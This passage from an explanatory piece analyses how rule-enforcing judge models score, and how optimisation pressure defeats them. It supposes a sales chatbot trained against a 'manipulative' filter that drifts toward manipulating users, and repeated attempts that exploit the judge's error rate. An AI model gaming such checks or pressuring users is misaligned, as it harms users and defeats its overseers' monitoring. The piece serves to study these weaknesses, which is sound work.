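All these measurements depend on which cases the researchers include. Suppose 2% of requests to an assistant are contested, and the model that enforces the rules gives an acceptable verdict on 99% of the clear requests but only half of the contested ones. Its overall score is 98%, which looks excellent.

Now suppose the company trains a chatbot to write messages that persuade users to subscribe, and uses the same enforcing model to block any message that is "manipulative". Training rewards messages that sell and pass the check. If pressuring users increases sales, the most profitable messages that pass will tend to be the ones closest to manipulation, so the chatbot's messages will drift toward that boundary even if it doesn't intend this. If 60% of them are contested, the enforcing model's score falls to about 70%, although neither the rule nor the model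 has changed.

Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose the enforcing model wrongly passes 2% of clearly manipulative messages. A person who writes one such message has a 2% chance of getting it through. A system that tries 200 different ones has a chance of

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

of getting at least one through, if the errors are independent. Training then reinforces the message that succeeded.

Averages can hide this weakness. A rule with 49 clear cases and one even split has a DELTA score of only 0.02, but a system that can choose its cases may produce the split one every time. The stress tests give some idea of how much selection matters. The share of requests on which all five models failed rose from 1.1% to 5.1% when the researchers picked the requests that divided the models most. They did this to study the specification, and no system was rewarded for finding such requests. A system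 that was rewarded for it might find worse ones.

He and colleagues define the right goal mathematically, as finding the wording that minimizes disagreement in the *worst* scenario. But in their experiments, they chose revisions by average disagreement over a small set of difficult conversations and reported the average over 5,000 ordinary ones. To get closer to the stated goal, a person or another model would have to search for cases that divide readers of the revised rule, and repeat the search after every revision.

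A company could also keep its system away from the boundary, for example by letting its chatbot send a message only if at least 90% of people would consider it acceptable. The chatbot's messages would then move toward the 90% threshold, where most people still have no objection. This rule would block some harmless messages, which seems reasonable for sales pitches but not for medical advice. The rule also requires a good estimate of how people would divide on each message, and the chatbot would learn to exploit errors in that estimate too.
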